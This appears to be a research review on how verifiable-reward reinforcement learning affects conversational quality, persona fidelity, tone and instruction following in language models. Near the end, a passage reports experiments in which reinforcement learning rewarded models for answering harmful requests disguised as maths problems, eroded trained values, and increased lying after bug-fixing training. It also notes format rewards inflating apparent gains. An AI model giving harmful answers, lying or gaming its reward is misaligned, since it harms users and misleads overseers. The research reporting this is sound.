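Training on maths problems with verified answers raised the base model's score from 4.3 to 29.9 on AlpacaEval and from 26.5 to 64.2 on Arena-Hard, even though the reward never scored conversation. Some of the improvement comes from learning to answer the question and then stop, which is enough to win many comparisons against a model that doesn't. The base model ran into the 4,096-token limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard prompts, which usually means rambling or repetition. After maths training, this happened on 3.2%.

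The improvement then levelled off. After 5 passes through the maths problems the model scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval, after 10 passes 29.7, and after 15 passes 29.9. The chat-trained model scored 42.4, 45.1 and 61.2 at the same points. The score of the model trained on web questions with the verifier was still rising slowly, from 31.2 to 35.1 over the last 5 passes. More such training might have raised it further, but General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model that used the same verifier and 46 times as many web questions, reached only 30.3.

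In these runs, correctness rewards left conversational quality below what other training achieved, but no worse than before. This calls for more training on conversation. If the rewards had made conversation worse, developers would instead need to change the reasoning training or protect the model from it.

A base model has hardly any conversational skill to lose, however, so it is a poor test for damage. Yin and colleagues also ran the experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a better test because it had already been through assistant training. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 20.8 to 23.3 with verified maths and to 23.0 with verified web questions. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 26.0 to 27.2 with maths but fell to 25.0 with web questions. Training on chat prompts with the reward model raised AlpacaEval to 35.1 and Arena-Hard to 45.9. Again, correctness training did no clear harm but helped much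 less.

The results were similar on Qwen3-8B-Base, a model twice the size. Training on verified maths raised its AlpacaEval score from 14.2 to 35.6, while chat training raised it to 63.6. The two trained models scored 82.4 and 81.0 on MATH500.

### Mixing the two kinds of training

Since chat training alone gave good results in both areas, Yin and colleagues tested whether adding a verifier would still help. They trained on half maths and half chat prompts. When the reward model scored everything, the trained model reached 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval. When a verifier scored the maths half, the results were 81.0 and 46.5. They conclude that the verifier helps a little on competition maths but lowers the AlpacaEval score.

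The verifier may not have improved maths performance. The researchers trained the version without a verifier twice, and the other run scored 80.6 on MATH500, almost as high as the version with one. On AlpacaEval, the two runs scored 52.5 and 54.0, both well above the 46.5 of the version with a verifier, so the drop in conversational quality looks more reliable. But the verifier itself may not have caused that drop. When the researchers used both rewards, they divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring the two closer in scale, which also changed how strongly those scores could influence training.

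They then applied the rewards one after the other, with a full run for each.

| Order of training | MATH500 | AIME 2024–2026 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with verifier, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then maths with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Web with verifier, then chat | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, then web with verifier | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

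The model trained on maths and then chat had the highest MATH500 and AIME scores of all the 4-billion-parameter models that Yin and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, though it received twice as much training as a single run. AlpacaEval scores were higher when chat came before either maths or web questions. Arena-Hard scores hardly depended on the order for maths and chat, but for web questions and chat they were higher when chat came last.

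Training on chat and then maths is the only case in the study where correctness training clearly lowered a conversation score. AlpacaEval fell from 61.2 to 52.2, while Arena-Hard rose slightly from 79.4 to 80.2. General damage to conversation from the maths stage should have lowered both scores. AlpacaEval scores also varied a lot within the study. The chat-trained model had gained 16 points in its last 5 passes, and versions of it trained with two smaller reward models reached only about 54. A single 9-point fall on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of damage, though enough to be worth checking elsewhere.

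### Correctness training after preference training

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide such a check in *Nemotron-Cascade*, using models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained with preference rewards first and rule-based rewards afterwards, with no KL penalty to protect what the model had learned, and ran Arena-Hard after each stage. One rule-based stage trained the model to follow checkable instructions, such as a word limit, and another rewarded correct maths answers and penalized mixing languages.

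| Model | After SFT | After preference training | After instruction training | After maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, always reasons at length | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 |
| 8B, long reasoning optional | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| 14B, always reasons at length | 76.9 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 89.3 |

Preference training raised scores by 16 to 20 points, and the two rule-based stages then lowered them by 3 to 6. Most of the loss came from the instruction stage, even though Wang and colleagues had taken steps to limit it. In early experiments, a purely rule-based reward had done more harm, because a badly written summary earned the full reward if it was short enough. For the two models that always reason at length, Wang and colleagues added the preference model's score to the reward.

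The maths stage lowered the Arena-Hard scores of all three models by 1 to 2 points. Wang and colleagues attribute most such changes to variation between evaluations and to the choice of checkpoint. That would explain any one of the falls, but it is less convincing for all three together, so a small real loss seems likely. Later training on code and software engineering did not increase the loss, and the 14-billion-parameter model finished at 89.5. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting.

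The same experiment supports Yin and colleagues' claim that conversational training can improve reasoning. Preference training contained no maths or programming prompts, yet it raised scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, by about 10 points and on the 2025 AIME by up to 3.5. Wang and colleagues attribute these gains partly to less rambling, which left more of the token limit for useful work. Preference training also lowered scores for obeying checkable instructions by about 14 to 21 points, and the instruction stage had to restore them.

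In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved instruction-following training to the start for the successor model. They had found that it could lower Arena-Hard scores, whereas preference training with their newer reward model barely affected instruction following. Preference training could therefore come later and repair any harm from the earlier stage.

Their model has 30 billion parameters, and they used a newer version of Arena-Hard that scores creative writing separately from difficult, mostly technical requests. In one comparison, 160 steps of preference training raised the score on difficult requests from 71.5 to 80.7. The score on creative writing, which no rule could have checked, rose from 40.6 to 71.2. An average over all prompts can hide such a difference.

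### Long reasoning and conversation

Yin and colleagues trained their models to answer without an extended chain of thought, so their results don't show whether long reasoning itself makes a model worse at conversation. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested this by training models to reason at length about everyday requests, with a preference model scoring the final response. They also trained a matching version of each model that answered directly.

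When training started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version that reasoned before answering averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks, while the version that answered directly averaged 35.8. On a creative-writing benchmark they scored almost the same, 84.3 and 83.6. Long reasoning can therefore help conversation when the reward covers conversation, and it does not have to make a model's writing worse.

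Bhaskar and colleagues also compared their models with several public models trained for mathematical reasoning, which scored 10 to 25 points lower on average across chat and creative writing. This comparison is weaker evidence about correctness rewards, because the public models came from different developers and some had learned by imitating another model's solutions rather than through reinforcement learning.

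### Judges, human raters and tone

All the stage-by-stage scores above come from LLM judges. Yin and colleagues used Qwen2-72B-Instruct and repeated some comparisons with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Under Gemini, the chat-trained model's lead over the verified maths model shrank from 31.3 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard, but the order stayed the same. The size of the missed gain depends heavily on the judge. Adding a second LLM judge also can't rule out that language models and the reward model share a preference that people don't.

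There is much less evidence from human judgments. *DeepSeek-R1* reports votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models, but only for the finished model, so the votes can't show what effect the reasoning stage had.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the most relevant human ratings for a large model. During the development of Beam, Reflection's 501-billion-parameter model, people compared its responses with those of other models and rated each on nine attributes, including whether the tone suited the context. Five people labelled each pair. The developers used the ratings to produce an automatic judge, and they collected new ratings every two weeks because a judge that matched human ratings of an early checkpoint could become less accurate as the model changed. The judge predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, a rival model,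 and Beam's win rate with human raters was 56.3%.

This very close agreement shows that a carefully calibrated judge can track human preference. It does not validate the judges in the other studies, which were not regularly corrected in this way. Beam's developers trained one version for reasoning and agentic tasks and another for conversation and safety, then merged them, so Beam is not a large-scale repeat of Yin and colleagues' experiment. They compared the merged model with the two originals on coding, maths, tool use and long documents, but not on conversation, so the comparison cannot show how well the reasoning version would have talked to people.

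Tone is also hard to isolate in these ratings. One general quality factor explained most of the variation across the nine attributes and correlated at 0.95 with overall preference. People who liked a response tended to rate everything about it highly. Overall preference is therefore a reasonable summary of ordinary responses, but a reward can separate qualities that normally go together. For example, a tutor that became more accurate and slightly colder could keep the same overall score.

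Another limitation of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard is that they measure how a model handles general requests, while a maths tutor needs a good manner in the middle of a maths problem. When Beam's developers merged their two versions, the merged model learned maths entirely from the reasoning version and conversation entirely from the other. Tested on hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts, it still reasoned well, but it sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before it behaved like the conversational version. A model with an excellent chat score may therefore still answer an anxious pupil's question about fractions in the style it learned from competition maths.

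## Persona and tone after reasoning training

A chat benchmark doesn't measure whether a tutor told to talk like a ship's cook stays in character while it adds fractions. Researchers test this separately by giving a model a character and grading how well the model plays it. Oh and colleagues used this kind of test to compare a model before and after RLVR. Others have studied whether a model plays a role better or worse when it reasons before each reply.

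### Measuring persona fidelity

*PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that Oh and colleagues later used. It starts from a short persona description, such as "a cowboy". A language model picks suitable settings from a list of 150 and writes ten questions per setting for each of five tasks. The model under test answers in character, and two LLM judges grade its answers from 1 to 5 using a rubric with a sample answer for each grade.

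The five tasks cover different parts of a performance:

- **Expected action:** whether the character does what such a person would do.
- **Action justification:** whether its reasons suit the persona.
- **Linguistic habits:** whether its vocabulary, tone and manner of speech fit.
- **Persona consistency:** whether it keeps to its attributes when somebody asks about them directly.
- **Toxicity control:** whether it stays civil under provocation.

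Of PersonaGym's measures, linguistic habits is the closest to tone. A model could score well on persona consistency by saying it is a cook when asked, and still explain fractions like a textbook. Toxicity control rewards civility whether or not it suits the character, so a model can improve its overall score by playing a rude character politely. *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that a model can also keep up a character's voice without correctly predicting what that person would do in a new situation. PersonaGym includes questions about actions, but its judges have only their own idea of what a cowboy, for example, would do.

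Samuel and colleagues tested ten models on 200 personas, and the models' average scores ranged from 3.64 to 4.51. GPT-4.1 scored exactly the same as Llama-3-8B, a much smaller and older model. Either general ability matters little for playing a role, or the test is too coarse to detect the difference.

Many traits rarely show in ordinary conversation, which makes them hard to grade. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *CharacterBench*, therefore wrote questions that draw out particular traits. For example, they ask a character from 17th-century England if it is familiar with computers, to check whether it keeps to the limits of its knowledge. They grade 11 dimensions, including memory, behaviour, empathy and how human the character sounds. People scored 22,859 samples, and Zhou and colleagues used some of them to train an automatic judge that agreed with human raters more closely than GPT-4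 did. However, each test grades a single reply, often to a question designed to elicit the trait. A model playing a tutor could pass and still drop its persona after ten turns, or whenever nothing in the conversation prompts it.

Most of these scores depend on LLM judges, which can be poor at recognising characters. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked judges to identify the speaker in dialogue from novels, scripts and video transcripts. The best models were right about 69% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. Grading a reply against a written persona may be easier than this, but a judge that confuses characters could also miss a lapse. An overall grade can also hide a lapse, such as one sentence of textbook prose in a reply that is otherwise in character. Such a sentence would stand out under the finer method described in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025),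 in which a judge separately scores each sentence that reveals something about a personality trait.

### Two released models as kindergarteners

Oh and colleagues first compared two released models on MATH500. They told both models to act as a kindergartener and asked an LLM judge which one sounded more like one. The judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was trained without RLVR, in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen3-32B, which was trained with it, in 33.0%. The rest were ties.

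This is weak evidence about the effects of RLVR, because the models come from different companies and differ in size, pretraining data and every later stage of training. Oh and colleagues say they compared released models to find broad patterns, not to isolate causes.

The kindergartener persona also favours a model that is worse at maths. When asked for the distance between two points on a grid, the Llama model replied that its teacher had only taught it the numbers 1 to 10. The reply is convincing for a kindergartener, but the answer is wrong. A judge looking for childlike replies could prefer the model that is weaker at maths even if both models were equally good at playing the persona.

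### A controlled comparison

Oh and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment in which every version started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and rewarded only correct answers.

PerMix-RLVR added personas to the prompts and changed nothing else. Each problem came with a system prompt drawn at random from 25 personas, including an economist, an anxious person, a master chef and Harry Potter. The tests for all versions used 16 other personas, although one of these, a kindergartener, is fairly close to the elementary school student used in training.

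Other versions were trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one on the ordinary GSM8K solutions and another on solutions that GPT-5-mini had rewritten to suit a persona in the prompt.

| Training | Persona consistency | Linguistic habits | Toxicity control | Average of all five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | 2.44 | 2.91 | 2.76 |
| SFT, ordinary solutions | 2.53 | 2.31 | 2.72 | 2.39 |
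| SFT, solutions rewritten in character | 3.31 | 2.25 | 3.13 | 2.77 |
| RLVR | 3.06 | 2.13 | 3.25 | 2.79 |
| PerMix-RLVR | 3.41 | 2.44 | 3.03 | 2.87 |

Persona consistency, Oh and colleagues' main measure of role-playing, fell 0.13 below its starting level after RLVR and rose 0.22 above it after PerMix-RLVR. These changes are small on a five-point scale, and Oh and colleagues give no margin of error for them.

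Each task score appears to be an average of only 32 grades. Every score is a multiple of 1/32, rounded to two decimal places, as it would be if two judges each gave one whole-number grade per persona. If so, RLVR lost 4 points in total across 32 grades. If individual grades typically vary by about one point, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.25. Even the 0.35 gap between RLVR and PerMix-RLVR, which the paper's abstract presents as an 11.4% improvement, could then be due to chance.

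The score for linguistic habits fell further, from 2.44 to 2.13, and PerMix-RLVR only brought it back to its starting level. This score is the experiment's closest measure of tone. A drop is what one would expect if RLVR made models talk more like textbooks, but this one is only slightly larger than the same rough standard error.

The average over all five tasks rose from 2.76 to 2.79 after RLVR, mainly because toxicity control improved by 0.34. Without that task, the average fell from 2.73 to 2.67. Whether RLVR harmed role-playing in this experiment therefore depends on whether staying civil under provocation counts as part of role-playing.

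SFT on ordinary solutions lowered persona consistency more, to 2.53. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training a model to imitate impersonal solutions may harm its persona more than rewarding it for correct ones.

If PerMix-RLVR did help, it did so without rewarding the model for staying in character. The persona prompts made the model produce more answers in character, which training could then reinforce. Oh and colleagues caution that their style-filter theory does not predict the PersonaGym results, because the right response in role-playing depends on the persona. The method is still worth trying because it requires only a set of system prompts. Its effect on maths was mixed. It averaged 47.1% on MATH500, compared with 46.8% for ordinary RLVR, but 3.8% on the much harder 2024 AIME, compared with 5.8%.

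Sample replies to the distance problem show a subtler lapse. The RLVR model kept a childish voice, talked about toy cars and called the Pythagorean theorem a secret code, then stopped at √117. The PerMix-RLVR model said that a friend had explained how to simplify this to 3√13. Oh and colleagues interpret the mention of a friend as a way to stay within what a child could know. But both replies sounded like a child while using formulas that no kindergartener has learned, and they differed mainly in how they excused that knowledge.

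### Robustness and fidelity

Oh and colleagues also wanted models whose accuracy does not depend on the persona. They measure this with the persona stability score (PSS):

PSS = accuracy under the worst persona / accuracy under the best persona

Before training, the Llama model's accuracy on MATH500 ranged from 28.6% to 46.0% depending on the persona, which gave it a PSS of 0.62. RLVR raised the PSS to 0.68, and PerMix-RLVR raised it to 0.82. Most of the difference between the two methods came from the worst persona, where accuracy was 34.0% after RLVR and 41.0% after PerMix-RLVR.

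Their theory predicts an improvement when training includes personas. If μ is the model's original accuracy on a problem under some persona, its accuracy under the ideal optimum becomes

e^(1/β)·μ / (e^(1/β)·μ + 1 − μ)

Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time when playing a kindergartener and 50% when playing a mathematician, which gives a PSS of 0.60. At β = 0.5, these accuracies rise to 76% and 88%, and the PSS rises to 0.86. As β approaches 0, both accuracies approach 100% and the PSS approaches 1.

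A high PSS is useful to someone who wants a persona's manner and correct answers, but a model can also get a perfect score by ignoring personas altogether. In another SFT run, Oh and colleagues put personas in the prompts but still trained the model to imitate the ordinary solutions, which taught it to disregard the persona. This model had the highest PSS on MATH500 of all those they trained, 0.88, but its persona consistency was only 2.88 and its average accuracy fell to 34.2%.

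Robustness and fidelity conflict when ignorance is part of the role. One of the 16 test personas is "dumb and lazy", and a model that played it faithfully would get more problems wrong and lower its PSS. The ship's cook creates no such conflict, because a model can talk about pies in that role and still add fractions correctly. PerMix-RLVR had both a higher PSS on MATH500 and higher persona consistency than ordinary RLVR, so the trade-off does not always hold.

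PSS also stops being informative on very hard problems. If a model's accuracy under any one persona is zero, its score is zero, no matter how well it does under the others. This happened to many of the models on the hardest programming problems.

### Reasoning before each reply

Early tests suggested reasoning hurt role-playing. In February 2025, Feng, Dou and Kong tested 24 models on six role-play benchmarks in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*. They had 17 ordinary models answer both directly and after writing out a chain of thought. The chain of thought tended to lower scores on four benchmarks and raise them on the other two. Models built for reasoning, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, generally did poorly.

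Feng and colleagues offer two explanations. One is attention diversion, in which a model that has to reason and play a role at the same time plays the role less well. The other is linguistic style drift, in which the structured, formal language of reasoning spreads into the reply. In their example, Jack Sparrow, the film pirate, learns that somebody has stolen his boat. Answering directly, GPT-4 Turbo had him insist that the boat was only "temporarily misplaced". After reasoning, it had him announce a plan to steal the boat back, which is a sensible response but less like him.

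They arrived at these explanations by reading cases in which one 7-billion-parameter model had done worse with a chain of thought. Reading cases can show what went wrong in them, but not how common each problem is or whether it caused the lower scores. Some of their benchmarks also graded replies by word overlap with a reference answer, a crude measure of character. Several of the reasoning models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, so the fact that they did worse than the models they were built from is evidence about imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

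*FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, October 2025) found a different pattern. It tested several models with thinking mode on and off, using GPT-4.1 to compare each reply with one GPT-4.1 had written. In English, thinking raised Qwen3-32B's score from 14.8 to 27.3 out of 100 and the larger Qwen3-235B's from 22.8 to 31.7, while Claude 4 Sonnet's barely changed. GPT-4.1's grades had an average correlation of 0.63 with human grades, so they were useful but far from perfect.

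Thinking helped more with well-known characters than with invented ones. With thinking, Qwen3-32B's English score rose from 16.8 to 32.8 for well-known characters, but only from 12.4 to 21.1 for invented ones. Qwen3-8B got worse at invented characters when it thought first. Wu and colleagues suggest that when a model reasons, it draws on what it already knows about a character and relies less on the description in the prompt. A tutor playing an invented ship's cook might therefore benefit less than a model playing Jack Sparrow, because the cook is described only in the prompt.

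Thinking also made all three Qwen3 models contradict established facts or the context more often in the Chinese part of the test. Wu and colleagues measured this indirectly, by having another model look for signs of hallucination in the judge's explanations. A longer chain of thought may produce bolder replies, which are more likely to contain errors.

Turning thinking on and off leaves a model's weights unchanged, so these results show the effect of reasoning before a reply, not of the reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) changes the style of reasoning, replacing generic reasoning with reasoning in character, including the character's prejudices and blind spots. *Character-R1* (2026) reports that adding checkable rewards for role-playing raised CharacterBench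 scores.

### Role-play in 2026 models

Tests of newer models suggest that reasoning training is compatible with good role-playing. The most detailed evidence is about what a character can know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) includes a scene in which a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. The model can read the Spanish but has to answer as somebody who can't. Each scene has a second version with a different hidden fact. Zhang counted how often replies named their own scene's hidden fact and subtracted how often they named the other version's, so that lucky guesses cancelled out.

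With thinking off, 11 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) leaked speech in a foreign language at a rate of 67 percentage points, and speech that the character couldn't hear at 72. Yet most of these models answered correctly when Zhang asked them, out of character, what the character could perceive.

Most of the leading commercial models did much better, even at their lowest reasoning settings. In the main tests, leakage never exceeded 1 point for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, or 9 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 5.5's leakage was 26 points when the scene listed only the languages the character spoke, but 3 with high reasoning effort.

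More reasoning rarely helped the open-weight models. When Zhang turned thinking on in seven of them, they leaked speech in languages their characters didn't understand about as much as before, on average. The average leak of speech the characters hadn't heard fell by 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B improved from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse with foreign speech, rising from 63 to 89. In one case, its reasoning included the fact that two people were gossiping in a language the character didn't understand, but its reply still revealed where the wallet was.

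These results can't show how much RLVR contributed to the successes or the failures, because the models also differ in many other ways. They do show that a single persona test can be fragile, since changing only the layout of the scene information raised Gemma-4-31B's leak from 0 to 62 points. The changes in PersonaGym scores after RLVR look very small compared with that increase.

Current models can also maintain a persona for a long time. *ANIMASK* (2026) tracked six of them through long simulated stories and scored how well their knowledge, relationships and traits matched the written persona. Average scores were between 87 and 96 out of 100 and typically did not decline over a story. Without a written persona, the match got worse as the story went on. Decisions followed the persona less reliably. At points of disagreement, which made up about a quarter of decisions, the persona determined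 what the character did 54% to 68% of the time with five of the models and 36% of the time with Gemini. Sounding like a character therefore appears to be a different skill from making decisions as that character would, which *Beyond Recall* also suggests.

The closest evidence on tone comes from *JaleesBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants are good spiritual company. Turning on thinking changed the scores of three models by at most 0.05, less than the uncertainty in the scores. Gemma-4-31B went from −0.34 to −0.30, GLM-5.1 from −0.18 to −0.17 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.23 to 0.20. The thinking mode did work, since Gemma solved a reasoning puzzle with it on that it failed with it off.

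### Character taught before reinforcement learning

A persona in a prompt lasts for one conversation. Developers also try to give a model a lasting character, often by training it on a written constitution that describes its values and behaviour. Later reinforcement learning on maths or code could erode that character.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) collects mixed findings from other researchers on whether character training survives later training. In some experiments, it persisted through later reinforcement learning or weakened only slightly. In others, later training on capabilities removed some of its effects, or a small amount of conflicting data erased them. The studies of capability training are the most relevant to RLVR, and they disagree. They also mostly concern safety and honesty, and a model could remain honest while becoming colder.

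In their own experiments, Khursheed and colleagues taught gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six particular cheeses and favour America. They then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking some of these rules, which is a much stronger pressure than leaving them out of the reward. For the tutor, the equivalent would be a bonus for rudeness. In one version, the model earned reward for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. After 60 steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model given the same reinforcement learning. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same.

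The two preferences are more relevant because the rewards for harmful answers and for cheating on code did not target them. The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived. The preference for America often eroded, with or without an opposing reward, even when following the constitution still earned part of the reward. So a trait can fade when nothing in the reward opposes it.

Reinforcement learning on bug-fixing tasks also increased lying on a test of honesty, even though nobody had deliberately made the tasks easy to cheat on.

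Khursheed and colleagues used a single 20-billion-parameter model and ran the character training once for each version of the constitution, so different traits may last in other models or training runs. But the contrast between the two preferences means that a developer can't check one trait after reinforcement learning and assume the others are intact. For example, a tutor might still say it is a ship's cook but no longer reassure nervous pupils.

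## Adapting to the request and to the person

A reward trains a model to adapt only if it favours different behaviour for different requests. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's format reward required the same tags on every prompt, and the training prompt always included an instruction to use them. A model that follows the instruction therefore scores the same as one that uses the tags regardless of it. The two models behave differently only when somebody asks for another layout, which never happens during training.

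Scoring a single reply causes a similar problem. Suppose a pupil writes only "I'm stuck on question 4". The tutor bot could ask to see the question and what the pupil has tried, but that reply contains no answer, so a verifier would score it 0 however well the conversation went afterwards. A guess at what the pupil meant would have some chance of scoring 1.

### Trained on one answer format, asked for another

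In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) tested whether training a model on one answer format makes it worse at using another. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote its final answer after four hash signs in 95.45% of responses to grade-school maths problems when asked to do so.

They trained two copies of the model with GRPO. They asked one copy for boxed answers and rewarded it for giving them, and did the same for the other copy with answers after hash signs. They then tested both copies with both requests on 1,319 problems. A program checked whether each response gave an answer in the requested format. A response counted as complying even if its answer was wrong or it used both formats. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a training run.

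| Seed | Used hash signs when asked, after boxed training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 60.12% | −35.33 |
| 84 | 25.62% | −69.83 |
| 85 | 97.95% | +2.50 |
| 86 | 59.51% | −35.94 |
| 87 | 21.08% | −74.37 |

In the four runs that got worse, almost every response that failed to comply put the answer in a box instead. The same four got worse when Chang and colleagues reworded the request in two other ways. The mismatch between training and request made almost no difference to accuracy when a more flexible checker searched the whole response, so the models could still solve the problems but put the answers in the wrong place.

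The conflict ran in one direction. Models trained on hash signs still used a box in at least 99.55% of responses when asked for one. Chang and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on how familiar the model already was with each format. With another model, OLMo-2, and the data formats JSON and XML, compliance began above 97% and the interference stayed below 1 point, so training on one format doesn't have to damage another.

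With 1,319 problems, the sampling error in each percentage is at most about 1.4 points, so the large differences between seeds come from training. These differences could not have affected the reward, because all five models used a box almost every time when asked for one. The objective did not determine how the models would respond to the other request, so their responses apparently depended on small chance differences in training. The average change was −42.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −81 to −4 if the five seeds are treated as a random sample.

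A developer who trained only with seed 85 would have concluded that the training was harmless. Before-and-after comparisons of tone and persona that rest on one training run per method could mislead in the same way. Because results vary between seeds, a simple but expensive remedy is to train several copies, test them on requests that the reward never covered, and keep one that complies.

A format requirement can also make a model appear to have learned more than it has. In a smaller Qwen model, accuracy under a strict format check rose by 64 points during training. Human annotators put the gain in correct answers at only 2 to 5 points, with a wide margin of error. When Chang and colleagues removed the format requirement from the reward but kept the correctness requirement, the gain under the strict check shrank from 63 points to 7.

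A response that complies with the request can still fail the user. In a test on competition problems, 67 of 500 responses from one model trained to use hash signs for its answers had the right answer in a box but a wrong one after the hash signs. In one of them, the model worked out −50 and then reported 50.

### Instruction following more broadly

Chang and colleagues tested an instruction that directly conflicts with the trained habit. Broader tests show smaller effects. IFEval is a benchmark of requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. DeepSeek-R1's IFEval score rose only from 71.7 to 72.0 during the reasoning-only stage of its training, and reached 83.3 by the end of training. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) also found that training on maths had little effect on general abilities, including instruction following,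 in Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3 and 14 billion parameters.

Guo and colleagues report that the finished DeepSeek-R1 is weaker than other models at producing structured output. They also found that it is sensitive to its prompt and performs worse with few-shot prompting, in which the user includes a few worked examples. Users often include such examples to show a model what kind of response they want. However, these results don't isolate the effect of the correctness reward, because they come from the finished model.

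Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* that reinforcement learning sometimes made models worse at following instructions attached to maths problems. Their benchmark, MathIF, adds one to three checkable conditions to each of 420 problems, such as avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. They trained four Qwen base models with GRPO. In the general 7-billion-parameter model, the share of responses that met every condition fell from 15.95% to 10.48%, while the average maths score rose from 13.6 to 28.4. Adding a small reward for marking off the reasoning kept compliance at 14.52%.

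The 5.5-point fall is a little over twice its standard error, and the other three models lost less than 2 points each. All four were base models that rarely followed the instructions before training, so this is modest evidence of harm. As with persona, SFT did more damage. Training the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate another model's long solutions reduced its compliance to 7.86%.

Long reasoning may explain part of the loss. When Fu and colleagues continued training a small reasoning model, it met every condition in 19.05% of responses if they capped responses at about 1,000 tokens during training, and in 14.29% if they allowed 8,000. When they repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, so the model evidently could follow many of the instructions it had been missing. However, its share of correct answers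 fell from 70.00% to 63.81%.

*When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and also found that explicit reasoning before an answer can make them follow instructions less well, without any further training. Some of the harm attributed to RLVR may therefore come from the longer reasoning it encourages, and a user could avoid that harm by turning reasoning off for simple requests.

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) count weaker instruction following as part of an "RLVR tax", along with overconfidence and greater safety and privacy risks. Their evidence on instruction following comes from earlier studies, including the one by Fu and colleagues, so it is not independent support. They say the tax is neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR.

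Tu and colleagues warn that studies often give an RLVR model more attempts per question than the model they compare it with, or use different prompts or versions of a test. When they matched these conditions, several well-known gains shrank or disappeared. Such mismatches could also make an RLVR model seem worse at following instructions than it is, particularly in comparisons between released models that expect different prompts. Tu and colleagues recommend either including instruction following in the reward or testing it separately.

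In one comparison on a set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 left only 81. The R1 tested was the finished model, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. A tutor with the same tendency would guess what "question 4" was instead of asking.

### Rewarding what happens later in a conversation

A reward based on a conversation's final outcome still may not measure how well the conversation went. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people to play customers in τ-bench, a test of AI customer-service agents. The benchmark's rule-based reward checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. They rated qualities such as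 efficiency and human-likeness almost the same in both sets of conversations. Known errors in the benchmark's tasks and rewards may explain part of the mismatch.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore reward a reply for where it leads. They give GPT-4o-mini a hidden goal, such as a document it wants written, and have it play the user. After each candidate reply, they simulate a few more turns of conversation and compute

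reward = average over simulated continuations of (task success + engagement − length charge)

Task success is measured against a reference, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. An LLM judge scores engagement from 0 to 1. The length penalty rises with the number of tokens the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the tutor bot asks the pupil to show it question 4. If 80% of the simulated conversations then end with the right answer, average engagement is 0.7 and the length penalty is 0.3, the request scores 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.2. If the bot guesses instead and only 40% of the conversations end with the right answer, with average engagement of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.4, the guess scores 0.5. Scoring only the first reply would have given the request no credit for task success.

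Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with this reward and compared it with the original model, with and without a prompt to ask follow-up questions. The version that did best on the maths task was trained on pairs of replies ranked by the reward.

| Measure, with a simulated user | Original | Prompted to ask questions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
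| Interactivity in maths, out of 100 | 44 | 46 | 60 |
| Similarity to the target document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
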